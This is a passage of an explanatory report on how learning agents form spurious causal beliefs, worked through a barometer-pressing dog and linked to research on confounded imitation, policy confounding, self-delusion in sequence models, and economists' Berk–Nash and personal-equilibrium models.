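The dog's table contains eight numbers and no statement about the weather, but we can still say fairly exactly what it means for the dog to hold a spurious causal belief. Scott, in *Detecting partial observability in decision processes and improving value with memory*, describes an "effective TD(0) model", the possibly incorrect world for which the one-step values would be right. In his example, an agent walks through a red room, a blue room and a second red room before reaching a purple one. The red rooms look alike, so the effective model merges them into a single room that leads to blue half the time and to purple the other half. One-step backups produce the values that would be correct if this merged room existed.

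We can construct the same kind of model for the dog. In the imaginary house, a dog that leaves on a high reading gets sun with probability 0.82(1 − f) + 0.5f, however the reading came about. This is 0.69 when f is 0.4. In the real house, P(sun | do(reading high)) is 0.5. The difference of 0.19 measures the spurious belief, because it is how much higher the chance of sun after pressing is in the imaginary house than in the real one.

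In the dog's records, the episodes in which it pressed and then immediately left without a coat have an average actual return of −1, not the estimated 1.92. Scott and his collaborators use such differences between one-step values and full returns to detect aliasing.

However, the table doesn't determine what the belief is about. A value of 1.92 for pressing would also be correct in a house where pressing had no effect on the weather but the owner gave the agent a biscuit worth 3.07 in the next period. We describe the error as a belief about sunshine because we know that the value came from sunny walks taken when the reading was untouched.

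The belief is also more rigid than a person's would be. Suppose the dog came to dislike sunshine and enjoy getting wet. A person with those tastes who thought that high readings brought sunshine would see at once that pressing was now pointless. The dog's table stores only rewards from before its preferences changed, so the dog would keep pressing until enough new walks had changed the numbers.

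## When experience corrects the belief and when it does not

The DQN dogs pressed the barometer thousands of times and still drew the wrong conclusion. This is a problem for the common and reasonable view that an agent learning from its own actions can't confuse correlation with causation for long, because it intervenes on the world every time it acts. Schulte and Poupart defend this view, and their argument holds for the dog's press, but the dog then uses the result incorrectly.

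### Why an agent's own actions reveal their effects

Rewards and new observations come after the action, so they can't have caused it. If an action and a later reward are correlated, either the action influences the reward or something earlier influences both. P(reward | observation, action) can therefore differ from P(reward | observation, do(action)) only if the observation leaves out a common cause of the action and the reward.

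The next premise is about who chose the action. An agent that learns online, by acting in its environment, chooses on the basis of what it has observed, so it has access to the causes of its own choices. Schulte and Poupart call a set of observations action sufficient if it includes every direct cause of the action. Once we hold those causes fixed, the action carries no further information about anything hidden, and the two probabilities agree:

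P(reward | observation, action) = P(reward | observation, do(action))

The same holds for the next state. Action values consist of rewards and the values of next states, so it holds for them too.

Schulte and Poupart apply this argument to both on-policy and off-policy learning. An agent that sometimes explores at random and otherwise follows its current policy uses the same observations in both cases. By their argument, a replay buffer of the agent's own past experience doesn't hide the causes of its actions.

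### Two correct estimates and a bad join

The dog example with random pressure is consistent with the argument. The dog looks at the barometer and the window to decide whether to press. By our own arithmetic from Ashton's parameters, sun follows half of the presses the dog chooses and would also follow half of the presses we forced on it, so P(sun | press) and P(sun | do(press)) are both 0.5.

The estimate for leaving is also correct as an average. At a pressed share of 0.4, the dog gets sun on 69% of its coatless exits on a high reading. It would get sun just as often if we sent it out at random from the same mixture of high readings.

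A one-step backup combines two true statements: pressing always produces a high reading, and leaving on a high reading is followed by sun 69% of the time. Combining them gives a 69% chance of sun after pressing and then leaving, which would be correct only if it made no difference how the reading came to be high. The true figure is 50%. The estimate is wrong because pressure confounds the reading (though not the press) with the weather, and the dog treats the reading as the whole state.

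Schulte and Poupart's result on action values doesn't have this gap, because it is about the agent's epistemic state, which pairs the current observation with a belief state. The belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden variables, which the agent updates from its past observations and actions. An untouched high reading and a pressed one would put the dog in different epistemic states, because only the untouched one is a sign of high pressure. Ashton's dogs had one entry for both readings (the aliasing described earlier), so the result doesn't cover them.

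Pressing partly corrects the belief that it works. A dog that presses at every low reading and walks out at every high one takes half of its walks after a press, so its pressed share is 0.5, which is high enough that pressing no longer looks worthwhile in the table. But when the dog stops pressing, its new records contain hardly any pressed readings, and pressing looks attractive again. A dog that learned only from recent records should therefore alternate between pressing and not pressing. A large buffer should smooth these swings but not determine which behavior the dog ends up with. Ashton reports only the policies at the end of training, when all ten dogs were pressing. This result is more uniform than the calculation suggests, so the table doesn't fully explain it.

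### Demonstrators who know the pressure

Schulte and Poupart's premise about choices fails when somebody else chose the actions. To see how, change the dog's house so that the pressure stays the same all day. (In the original, a new pressure arrives before the press takes effect, so with random pressure a press can't be a clue to the weather on the walk.) The people in the house hear the pressure on the radio and like the barometer to agree with it. They press the button on 80% of high-pressure days and 20% of low-pressure days. A learner then receives records of their presses and the weather, but not of the pressure. These are the expected counts over 1,000 days (own arithmetic, like the other figures for this house):

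| Pressure | Did they press? | Days | Sunny days |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 400 | 360 |
| High | No | 100 | 90 |
| Low | Yes | 100 | 10 |
| Low | No | 400 | 40 |

They pressed on 500 days, and 370 of those were sunny, so P(sun | press) = 0.74. On days without a press, the probability of sun was 0.26. But the button does not affect the weather. It is sunny 90% of the time at high pressure and 10% of the time at low pressure, with or without a press. For a learner that presses without knowing the pressure, P(sun | do(press)) is therefore 0.5, as in the original house. Going out without a coat after a press appears to be worth 3.84, but its actual value is 0.

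The changes that would help Ashton's dogs don't work here. Longer returns credit a press with the reward that followed it, but in these records that reward is misleading. A separate entry for pressed readings doesn't help either, and a million more days would only make the estimate of 0.74 more precise. Recording the pressure would help, because the learner could then work out how often sun follows a press at each pressure and average the two rates, weighting each rate by how common that pressure is. Statisticians call this back-door adjustment, and here it gives 0.5.

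The learner could also test the button by pressing it on 100 days without knowing the pressure. It should then see about 50 sunny days instead of 74, a gap of about five standard errors. However, it has to keep its own 100 presses separate from the household's 500. If it pools them, it gets 420 sunny days out of 600, and the estimate only falls to 0.70.

Schulte and Poupart find the same kind of gap in a football example. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores if the goalkeeper is unwell. Half the players and half the goalkeepers are healthy. A coach who can see positions but not injuries finds that half the shots from close range go in. If the coach then orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter score, because half are injured. A player who learns from personal experience doesn't have this problem, since players know whether they are healthy.

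Learning from another policy's records can be safe when the agent sees everything that policy saw. AlphaGo started by learning from the games of Go masters, and because Go has no hidden information, it could see everything on the board that they could. Schulte and Poupart conclude that the trouble arises when an agent learns offline from another policy's records and some of the relevant variables are hidden.

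### The brake light

A learner can also misread a demonstrator even when it sees all of the demonstrator's inputs. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019). A network learns to drive by copying a human, and its input includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the network can achieve a low training error by braking only when the light is on. The light predicts the driver's next action well, because someone who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later. But the light is an effect of braking, so a car that relied on it completely would never start to brake.

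This policy reacts to an indicator and does not act to change it, unlike the dog, which presses the barometer to get something. The car brakes only when a light is on, but only its own braking would turn that light on. The policy's error concerns why the human braked, rather than what makes a journey safe.

The source of the confounding depends on how we describe the example. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The survey instead stresses that the learner has all the driver's inputs but doesn't know which of them the driver used. Schulte and Poupart point to timing. If the records are too coarse to separate the braking from the light, both get the same time stamp, and the learner treats an effect of the action as part of the situation that preceded it. De Haan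 and colleagues proposed a correction based on finding the true causes of the expert's actions, but tested it only in simplified, synthetic versions of the problem.

### A policy that knows more than its model

An agent's own behavior can mislead it, just as a demonstrator's can. In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) studied agents that plan with a learned model of the consequences of their actions. Predicting every future camera image takes a lot of computation, so some designers use a partial model, which leaves out some or all of what the agent will observe.

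In their FuzzyBear example, an agent walking in a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability, and either hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. An agent that commits in advance to hugging whatever it meets has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Suppose the agent has already learned to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. Its partial model predicts the reward from the plan "visit the forest, then hug" without taking the kind of bear into account. Nearly every hug in the agent's records went to a teddy, so the model predicts a reward close to 1. In a second version, the agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6. The forest is worth at most 0.5, even to an agent that always responds correctly to the bear. But the model predicts a higher reward for the forest than for home as soon as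 more than about 73% of past hugs went to teddies (own arithmetic).

The policy sees the bear, but the partial model that learns the value of hugging does not. Action sufficiency has to hold for whichever part of the agent does the learning, so this agent is not a counterexample to Schulte and Poupart, even though it learned online from its own actions. More visits to the forest won't correct the model as long as the agent keeps looking at the bear before it decides, because each visit adds another hugged teddy or another grizzly that it ran away from.

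Rezende and colleagues calculated what such a model would learn from each of 500 randomly generated policies. The better the policy, the more over-optimistic the model's predictions were. When they trained models and used them for planning, the agent with the uncorrected model consistently chose the forest even though staying at home was better. An agent with an uncorrected model also earned noticeably less reward in a small version of Pac-Man.

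They correct this by giving the model a variable that lies between what the agent saw and what it did, such as the action it intended before random exploration occasionally replaced it. The intended action carries information about the bear. Because exploration sometimes makes the agent hug a bear it meant to run from, the model can learn what hugging does both when the agent meant to hug and when it meant to run.

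### Taking one's own action as evidence

Systems that imitate by prediction can make the mistake while acting. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do with words. A sequence model trained on records of an expert can imitate the expert by predicting the expert's next action and then taking it.

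In the smallest example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize, so a prize follows every choice in the records. The model has no information about where the prize is and picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, as it would the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is 50%. They call this self-delusion. In the house with the radio, a sequence model that had just pressed the button would raise its probability of high pressure from 0.5 to 0.8 and give sun a probability of 0.74.

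Ortega and colleagues show how the delusion can survive bad results. They simulated a choice among five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that treats its own pick as the expert's therefore multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by six. If the machine doesn't pay out, the model divides those odds by three, which still leaves them twice as high as before the pick (calculated here from their probabilities).

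In one simulated run, the model played the same inferior machine in 19 out of 20 rounds, although that machine paid only five times. A second run also settled on an inferior machine, and a third found the best one. In three other runs, the model treated its own picks as interventions, so it learned only from the payouts, and it moved to the best machine each time. Three runs of each kind illustrate the mechanism but are too few to show how often it does damage.

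Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this error because its models take the agent's action as given and predict what follows. Ortega and colleagues were more concerned about language models, which process their own earlier sentences and the user's as one stream of text. They imagine a fast-food chatbot that returns to its claim about cheeseburgers however often a customer corrects it. They expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and large when the observations are ambiguous and the system can't collect new data.

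Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the learner acts, the expert says what the right action would have been, and the interaction continues from the learner's action. The method needs an expert present during training. Records of the expert's behaviour are generally not enough, even if they include every possible sequence, because what the expert knew influenced every action in them. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from records alone as an open problem.

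### Habits that work only on the usual path

The misleading correlations discussed so far came from the environment or from a person or system that knew more than the learner. An agent can also create one by behaving consistently. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

The main example is a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end gives a reward of 1. The other goal gives a reward of -1. A trained agent goes up immediately if the signal is green and down if it is purple, taking a different path to each goal. Because its position then shows which signal it saw, it can choose the correct goal without remembering the signal.

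To test this, Suau and colleagues trained agents in the normal maze and then put them in the Frozen T-Maze, where ice in the middle made them slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that relied on its position then headed for the wrong goal.

In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Its current observation doesn't show whether it has the key. During training it starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it gets close to the door. In the test it starts close to the door without the key, and wrongly infers from its position that it has the key.

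The formal definition compares two averages. Let h be the agent's history of observations and actions, and let Φ(h) be the part of the history that it keeps and uses. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some history and action a,

R^π(Φ(h), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(h)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. On the left is the expected reward over the histories that the policy actually produces. On the right, the operator do(Φ(h)) sets the retained variables and takes in every history that matches them, whether or not the policy would ever produce it. In the maze, an agent that keeps only its position gets 1 for reaching the green goal as long as it follows its policy. Over all the histories that lead to that goal, the reward could be 1 or −1.

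The policy influences both the agent's position and its later reward, so the two are correlated, just as a barometer's reading is correlated with the weather because air pressure affects both. *Breaking Habits* (2025), which looks for a remedy, points out that in research on confounded imitation, the agent does not contribute to the correlation in this way.

Policy confounding also requires the agent to discard information. A table with an entry for every history avoids it, but a neural network can learn to ignore an input that no longer affects its results, even when the agent observes the full state. In a third environment, Diversion, the observation shows the agent's row and column, but the best path stays in the top row, so the network can learn to ignore the row. It then fails when an obstacle forces the agent into the bottom row.

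Suau and colleagues trained DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimization, an on-policy algorithm) ten times each in all three environments. PPO's score in the altered environments rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on one path. DQN was still doing well in both the original and the altered environments long after it had found the best policy.

DQN handled the ice when its buffer held 100,000 experiences, but its score in the icy maze got worse when the buffer held only the latest 10,000. A small buffer soon discards the early exploration and fills up with near-identical trips by recent policies. Continued exploration could make up for this in the T-Maze. DQN handled the ice there even with the small buffer if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, and PPO's decline disappeared when random moves replaced 20% of its actions during training. Neither change solved Key2Door.

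### Why a replay buffer helps in the maze and not in the house

Ashton's DQN dogs failed while the on-policy dogs succeeded, but Suau and colleagues found the reverse for the two kinds of algorithm in their experiments. The results are compatible because the correlations have different origins.

The barometer and the weather are correlated because both depend on air pressure, which the dog's policy does not affect. Sun follows 82% of untouched high readings whether the dog that recorded them was exploring at random or following a practiced routine. Pooling records from a hundred policies preserves the correlation among untouched readings and changes only how many pressed readings are mixed in with them.

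In the T-Maze, position correlates with the goal only because the trained agent goes up on green and down on purple. An untrained agent that wanders at random is as likely to be on the upper path after a purple signal as after a green one. If each kind of agent contributes half of the pooled visits to the upper path, the signal was green in 75% of them, compared with 100% for the trained agent alone (own arithmetic). A network that relies on position will therefore make errors on the untrained agent's older records, and training will push it back towards using the signal.

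That works only because the signal is still available. Suau and colleagues gave their networks a stack of past observations in the environments that required memory. Ashton's networks had no such record, so they couldn't tell the walks that followed a press from the others. If we removed the signal from the maze agent's input, a larger buffer would not help it find the right goal after slipping on the ice. But if we added the last action to the dog's input, the early random presses in its buffer would become useful, because they show what happens after a press.

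The two experiments also differ in that Ashton scored the dogs in situations their own policies led to, while Suau and colleagues put their agents in situations the agents' policies normally avoided. Ashton's A2C dogs never pressed the button, so every high reading they saw was genuine. After a press, going out without a coat is worth much less, so by Suau and colleagues' definition the best-scoring policy confounds the reading. If a child in the house pressed the button, an A2C dog would go out without its coat, just as a DQN dog would.

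Adding the last action to the A2C dog's input might not fix this for long, even for the dog's own presses. Once the dog stops pressing, its training data no longer include what follows a press, and the network could start to ignore the extra input. Neither Ashton nor Suau and colleagues tested this. An easy test would be to train such a dog until it stops pressing, then start it just after a press and see whether it goes out without its coat.

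## Rational by the light of a wrong causal model

A dog that presses the barometer can be choosing rationally by its own estimates. When the reading is low and the pressed share is 0.4, the dog's table lists a value of 1.92 for pressing and 1.84 for leaving in a coat, so the dog presses. The mistake is in how the algorithm calculated the 1.92. Economists have a theory of such agents, which learn from accurate records and choose the best option by their own estimates, but use a wrong causal model. The theory also covers the long run, when the agent's behaviour has shaped the records it learns from.

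### The dieter's dilemma

In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, Spiegler (2016) models an agent that has a causal graph, which may be wrong, and estimates the strength of each arrow from long-run data. One example is the dieter's dilemma, which Spiegler (2017) presents using a dietary supplement in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*.

A person's health is good with probability 0.5, whether or not they take a supplement. A blood chemical is abnormal only in people who are in poor health and don't take the supplement. Good health adds 1 to the person's payoff and taking the supplement subtracts k, so the best choice is never to take it.

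In the true graph, the supplement and health both affect the chemical. The dieter instead believes in a causal chain where the supplement affects the chemical and the chemical affects health. The chemical is the indicator, and taking the supplement is a way of pressing it.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people take the supplement. These are the expected counts (own arithmetic from Spiegler's parameters):

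| Supplement | Health | Chemical | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | Normal | 250 |
| Yes | Poor | Normal | 250 |
| No | Good | Normal | 250 |
| No | Poor | Abnormal | 250 |

The dieter multiplies along the chain. Writing a for the action, c for the chemical and h for health, the believed chance of good health after an action is

Σ p(c | a) p(h | c)

where the sum runs over the two values of c. Both factors come straight from the table. Everyone who takes the supplement has a normal chemical level, and of the 750 people with a normal level, 500 are healthy. The dieter therefore expects good health with probability 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 after taking it. Without the supplement, the level is normal only half the time, and nobody with an abnormal level is healthy, so the answer is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3. The supplement seems to raise the chance of good health by a third, when in fact it is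 1/2 either way.

The product would be correct if, among people with the same chemical level, those who took the supplement were as healthy as those who didn't. But in the table, among people with a normal level, everyone who skipped the supplement is healthy and only half of those who took it are. A normal level is evidence of good health only when the supplement didn't produce it, just as a high reading is evidence of fair weather only when nobody has tampered with the barometer.

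The dieter isn't treating the choice itself as a sign of health. Taking the supplement is uncorrelated with being healthy, so even evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by the outcomes they are evidence for, gives the dieter no reason to take the supplement.

### The same sum inside Q-learning

If we replace the supplement with the button, the chemical with the barometer reading and health with sunshine, Spiegler's formula gives the dog's believed chance of sun after a press:

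Σ p(reading | press) p(sun | reading)

A press always produces a high reading, so only one term is left. At a pressed share of 0.4 it is 0.69, the figure from the dog's imaginary house. Q-learning's one-step backup has the same form. On average, its target for an action is

r + γ Σ p(o′ | o, a) V(o′)

where V(o′) is the highest value stored for the next observation. The probability p(o′ | o, a) corresponds to p(c | a), and the stored value corresponds to p(h | c). In both formulas, the second factor ignores the action that led to the indicator's present state.

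The backup also includes an immediate reward, a discount and a choice of next action. Q-learning does not compute probabilities explicitly. Each update uses a single next observation, and common observations carry more weight in the average because they occur more often.

The true graphs also differ. The dieter reverses an arrow, since health affects the chemical, while the dog overlooks a common cause. But if pressure is random and we delete its column from the dog's records, the remaining columns follow the dieter's pattern, in which the press and the sun are independent and the reading depends on both. An agent that imposes a causal chain on such data makes the same error in both cases.

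### A belief that weakens as people act on it

In the table, half the people took the supplement. Let q be the share who take it. All of them have a normal chemical level, including the unhealthy ones, so the more people take it, the less a normal level says about health. The chance of good health given a normal level is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

and the supplement's believed benefit is half of that, 0.5 / (1 + q). When almost nobody takes the supplement, the benefit looks like 0.5. When everybody does, it looks like 0.25.

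Suppose that the cost k is one third. If nobody took the supplement, it would look well worth buying, and if everybody took it, it would look like a waste of money. Neither habit can last among people who act on what the records seem to show. The share stops moving only where the believed benefit equals the cost, at

q = (1 − 2k) / 2k

which is one half when k is one third.

Spiegler calls such a resting point a personal equilibrium, a term Kőszegi had used in work on another kind of preference. It is a long-run distribution over all the variables, including the agent's own action, in which every action the agent takes with positive probability is the best one according to the agent's graph, fitted to that same distribution. An ordinary optimal choice needs no such definition, because the best action doesn't depend on how often the agent has taken it before.

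The exact definition in Spiegler (2014), the working paper that first set out the framework, also makes the agent "tremble", meaning that it takes every action occasionally by accident, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, a population that never took the supplement would have no records of its effect on the chemical, and the formula would lack the data it needs. An equilibrium always exists, though it may require a mixture of actions. Spiegler also reads the long-run records as the experience of many earlier people who faced the choice once, so a mixture can mean that different dieters chose differently, without any of them choosing at random.

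In the mixed equilibrium, the average payoff is 0.5 − kq, which equals k (own arithmetic). So for costs between 0.25 and 0.5, a more expensive supplement leaves people better off. At a cost of 0.25 everyone buys it and the average payoff is 0.25, while at 0.5 nobody does and the payoff is 0.5.

The same error can make an agent avoid a useful action. In another of Spiegler's examples, public debt is high only when a government has spent freely and growth is low. The government should spend, because it values its social programmes and growth doesn't depend on spending in this model. But if it thinks debt causes low growth, its own records will seem to support austerity. Calculated as in the dieter example, spending appears to lower the chance of high growth by 0.5 if the government always spends and by 0.25 if it almost never does.

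Acting on a wrong model can occasionally remove all of its harm. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (Spiegler, 2021) considers people who forecast inflation from money growth. They believe that employment drives inflation and is unrelated to money growth, when inflation actually drives employment. If employment responds to inflation whether or not anyone expected it, their forecasts react too little to money growth. When the random disturbances to inflation and employment are equally large, the forecasts react half as strongly as they should (own arithmetic from Spiegler's formula).

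But if only unexpected inflation affects employment, their forecasts are as good as they can be. Correct forecasts leave only noise to move employment, so their behaviour makes employment unrelated to money growth, as they had falsely assumed it was. The dieters' behaviour only weakens the link between the chemical and health, and it stops weakening the link once the supplement seems only just worth taking.

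### Where the dog would settle

The dog's position under random pressure is almost the same as the dieter's. The numbers in this part are my own calculations from Ashton's parameters, with a discount factor of 0.95 unless stated otherwise.

Suppose that the dog goes out without a coat whenever the barometer reads high. On a low reading it presses with probability g, and otherwise leaves in its coat. Half of all episodes begin with a high reading, and another half times g reach one through a press. The pressed share is therefore

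f = 0.5g / (0.5 + 0.5g) = g / (1 + g)

Putting this into the earlier formula for the value of pressing gives

−1 + 4.864 / (1 + g)

which has the dieter's 1 / (1 + g) in it. Leaving in the coat is worth 1.84 whatever the dog has done in the past.

| Low readings on which the dog presses | Pressed share f | Pressing looks worth | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.86 | 3.48 |
| Half | 0.33 | 2.24 | 2.77 |
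| 71% | 0.42 | 1.84 | 2.47 |
| All | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.06 |

Constant pressing makes the coat look better, and giving up pressing makes pressing look better again. The two options look equally good when 4.864 / (1 + g) = 2.84, or g ≈ 0.71. At that point the dog's mean reward is about 2.47, compared with 3.48 for a dog that never presses and dresses according to the reading.

At the balance point, the dog still expects sun on 69% of walks after a press, when the true figure is 50%. Its belief has weakened only enough for pressing to look as good as the coat. Because of this belief, the dog also misses the best option, which is to wait for a genuine high reading and earn 4.12 on average. Waiting on a low reading looks worth only 1.29 to this dog, because its presses have lowered the value it expects from any high reading.

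This is a resting point of the model, but in Ashton's experiment all ten DQN dogs ended up pressing on every low reading, for a mean reward of 2.05. A finished DQN policy doesn't mix actions, so no single dog could have pressed 71% of the time. Instead, the dogs would have to switch back and forth during training, with about seven in ten in a pressing phase at any given moment. If each dog had stopped at a random moment in such a cycle, the chance that all ten would be pressing is about 3%. With the library's default discount factor of 0.99, the resting point moves to 78% and the chance rises to about 9%.

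The gap is larger with persistent pressure. Each press then does more damage, and that damage shows up in the records. A dog that ignored the window would settle at pressing on about 38% of low readings, for a mean reward of 2.44, whereas Ashton reports 0.87.

Personal equilibrium assumes that the records come from the agent's present behaviour, but a large replay buffer still holds the random exploration from the start of training. Whether Ashton's dogs were "rational" therefore depends on which records shaped their value estimates. If the records had come only from constant pressing, the tabular calculation would have favoured the coat, and pressing would have been a bad choice even under the dogs' own wrong model. They were maximizing within that model only if their value estimates still reflected a pressed share below about 0.42, and the published results don't show whether the estimates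 did.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Spiegler's agents have a fixed graph and are given long-run data, while Esponda and Pouzo's agents learn as they go. Esponda and Pouzo's concept, Berk–Nash equilibrium, originally covered situations in which one period's choice doesn't affect the next period's circumstances. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) extends it to problems like the dog's, in which an action changes what the agent faces next.

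Their agent starts with a set of possible models of how its actions change the world and updates its beliefs about them using Bayes' rule. The agent is misspecified if the set doesn't include the true model. With more data, a misspecified agent can settle on whichever model in the set fits best, but it can't learn the true one.

The measure of fit is a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If Q is the true model, Q_θ is a candidate, and m(s, x) is how often the agent takes action x in state s, then

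K(m, θ) = Σ m(s, x) E[ln (Q(s′ | s, x) / Q_θ(s′ | s, x))]

where s′ is the next state and the expectation uses the true probabilities. K is zero when the candidate is right about everything the agent actually does. Because of the weights m, errors about common situations count for a lot, and errors about situations that the agent never enters don't count.

A strategy and a set of long-run frequencies form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the strategy is optimal given the agent's belief, the belief puts all its weight on the best-fitting models, and the strategy produces those frequencies in the true world.

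The dog's resting point meets these conditions if we take the frequencies over many episodes. Suppose every model the dog considers has a single probability of sun for walks on a high reading, however the reading came about. The best-fitting value is the overall frequency of sun on such walks, which is 0.69 when the dog presses on 71% of low readings. Given that belief, pressing and the coat are tied for best on a low reading, so pressing 71% of the time is optimal, and doing so keeps the frequency at 0.69.

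Esponda and Pouzo's own example of a mixed equilibrium is a monopolist who chooses between a high and a low price. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the monopolist believes demand in each period is independent of the last. If the monopolist always charges the low price, it makes many sales, and the high price looks better because it would usually follow a sale. If it always charges the high price, sales are rarer and the low price looks better. For some demand conditions, the only equilibrium that remains when the monopolist occasionally experiments is a mixture of the two prices. Like the dog, the monopolist pools situations that differ because of its past actions, so a change in its policy changes the mix of situations it learns from.

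For some values, the monopolist's error leads to prices that are too low. The monopolist overlooks that a high price today reduces sales tomorrow, which by itself would suggest prices that are too high, but it also overlooks that a high price does relatively well just after a sale. Knowing which causal link an agent has missed is therefore not always enough to predict the direction of its mistake.

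Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions and the models meet some mild conditions. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) studies the case of infinitely many states and actions, which many economic applications need. *A Mathematical Programming Approach To Computing And Learning Berk-Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) recasts the search for an equilibrium as a set of linked linear programs, a kind of optimization problem for which efficient methods exist.

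These results describe the equilibria that learning can reach. Esponda and Pouzo note that their approach can't describe the path learning takes from a given starting point, or determine which starting points lead to which equilibria. A run of 100,000 episodes that begins with random behaviour may stop well short of any equilibrium.

### Wouldn't a rational agent test its model?

An obvious objection is that these agents could discover their error by counting. The dieter could compare people who take the supplement with people who don't and find that half of each group is healthy. The dog could count the sunny walks that follow a press. Neither would need a theory of causation to do this. On this objection, an agent that neglects such a simple check is not rational in any meaningful sense, however well it calculates afterwards.

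The theory supports the objection. Spiegler acknowledges that a dieter who drew a direct arrow from supplement to health, and had plenty of data, would correctly estimate its strength as zero. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent considers the true model, and the data always identify it, then equilibrium behaviour is optimal. The mistakes persist because the theorist has excluded the true model from those the agent considers.

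Part of Spiegler's reply, in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, is that nobody can take in the joint behaviour of many variables at once. People learn a few correlations and join them into a story, and the story determines which correlations they look for. Someone who is sure that the supplement works through the blood will check whether it changes the blood and whether the blood is correlated with health, but may see no need to compare the health of people who take it with that of people who don't.

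His other reply is that the data for the direct comparison may be missing. A dieter may have read one study of the supplement's effect on the chemical and another relating the chemical to health, but none relating the supplement to health. Doctors and patients often use a blood test as a stand-in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. The 2014 working paper gives the point about missing data a formal basis. Its agent has a large dataset with gaps and fills them in from the correlations it can see. Under certain conditions, the completed data are what a causal graph would have generated.

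This fits the DQN dog better than it fits most people. The replay buffer stores each step separately, so no single update includes both a press and the weather on the walk. The algorithm has the equivalent of the two studies but lacks the comparison that would settle the matter. A person in that position could look for the missing figures, but the dog's update rule has no step for doing so.

An agent with a wrong causal model can still pass the most natural check on its predictions, which is whether they are right on average. When half the people take the supplement, the dieter predicts good health for two thirds of those who take it and one third of those who don't. The average prediction is one half, which is correct. Spiegler proves that an agent's forecasts are right on average, whatever the data, exactly when its graph is "perfect", meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable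 are themselves directly linked. The dieter's chain is perfect because no variable in it has two direct causes.

The dog is falsely reassured in the same way, because its 69% is correct as an average over untouched and pressed readings. Only checking the two kinds of reading separately would expose the error.

Whether more experimentation helps the agent depends on what it does with the results. Suppose a dog has never touched the button and believes that pressing it makes the barometer read low, which none of its records contradict. It therefore waits for a high reading, which is the best possible policy. If it then tries the button a few times, it learns, correctly, that pressing makes the barometer read high. Because the dog has also had many sunny walks after high readings it did not cause, this new belief makes pressing on a low reading look better than waiting.

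Both situations have counterparts in Esponda and Pouzo's framework. A dog that never presses can be in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because an untested belief about the button doesn't affect the measure of fit. Esponda and Pouzo call an equilibrium perfect if it survives occasional experiments, and this one doesn't. They also find that experimenting can have negative value when actions change the agent's future circumstances, which can't happen in static problems. The dog's case is simpler, since it loses reward by using a correct finding in a model that can't represent the other half of the result.

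The objection does show that such an agent shouldn't be called rational without qualification. A person who takes the supplement for years could reasonably be blamed for never comparing the two groups. It is harder to say who should have made the comparison in the dog's case, because Ashton chose its observations and, by running DQN with the library's default settings, its one-step update rule.

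## Whether evidential decision theory recommends pressing

Ashton's dog presses its barometer because sun tends to follow high readings, so it seems to mistake a sign of good weather for a means of getting it. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts purely by what they are evidence for, does not recommend pressing in this case, although it does appear to in some others. The figures below were calculated for this report unless a source is named.

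### Good news and good effects

Richard Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory in the 1960s. According to this theory, the best act is the one that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the value of an act A as, in slightly shortened notation,

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) D(S & A)

where S runs over the possible states of the world and D(S & A) is how much the agent would like the result of doing A in state S. The probability is conditional on the act, so a state gets more weight whenever the act is a sign of it, even if the act does nothing to bring it about.

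Causal decision theory ranks acts by their effects. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin with a question that they think a person should ask about each possible act in a major decision: what would happen if I did it? In a simple version of the theory, the states are things that the act can't influence, so the agent leaves their probabilities alone:

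U(A) = Σ P(S) D(S & A)

The two formulas can disagree only if the act is evidence about a state that it doesn't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this kind of evidence with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more likely, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

### The press is not good news

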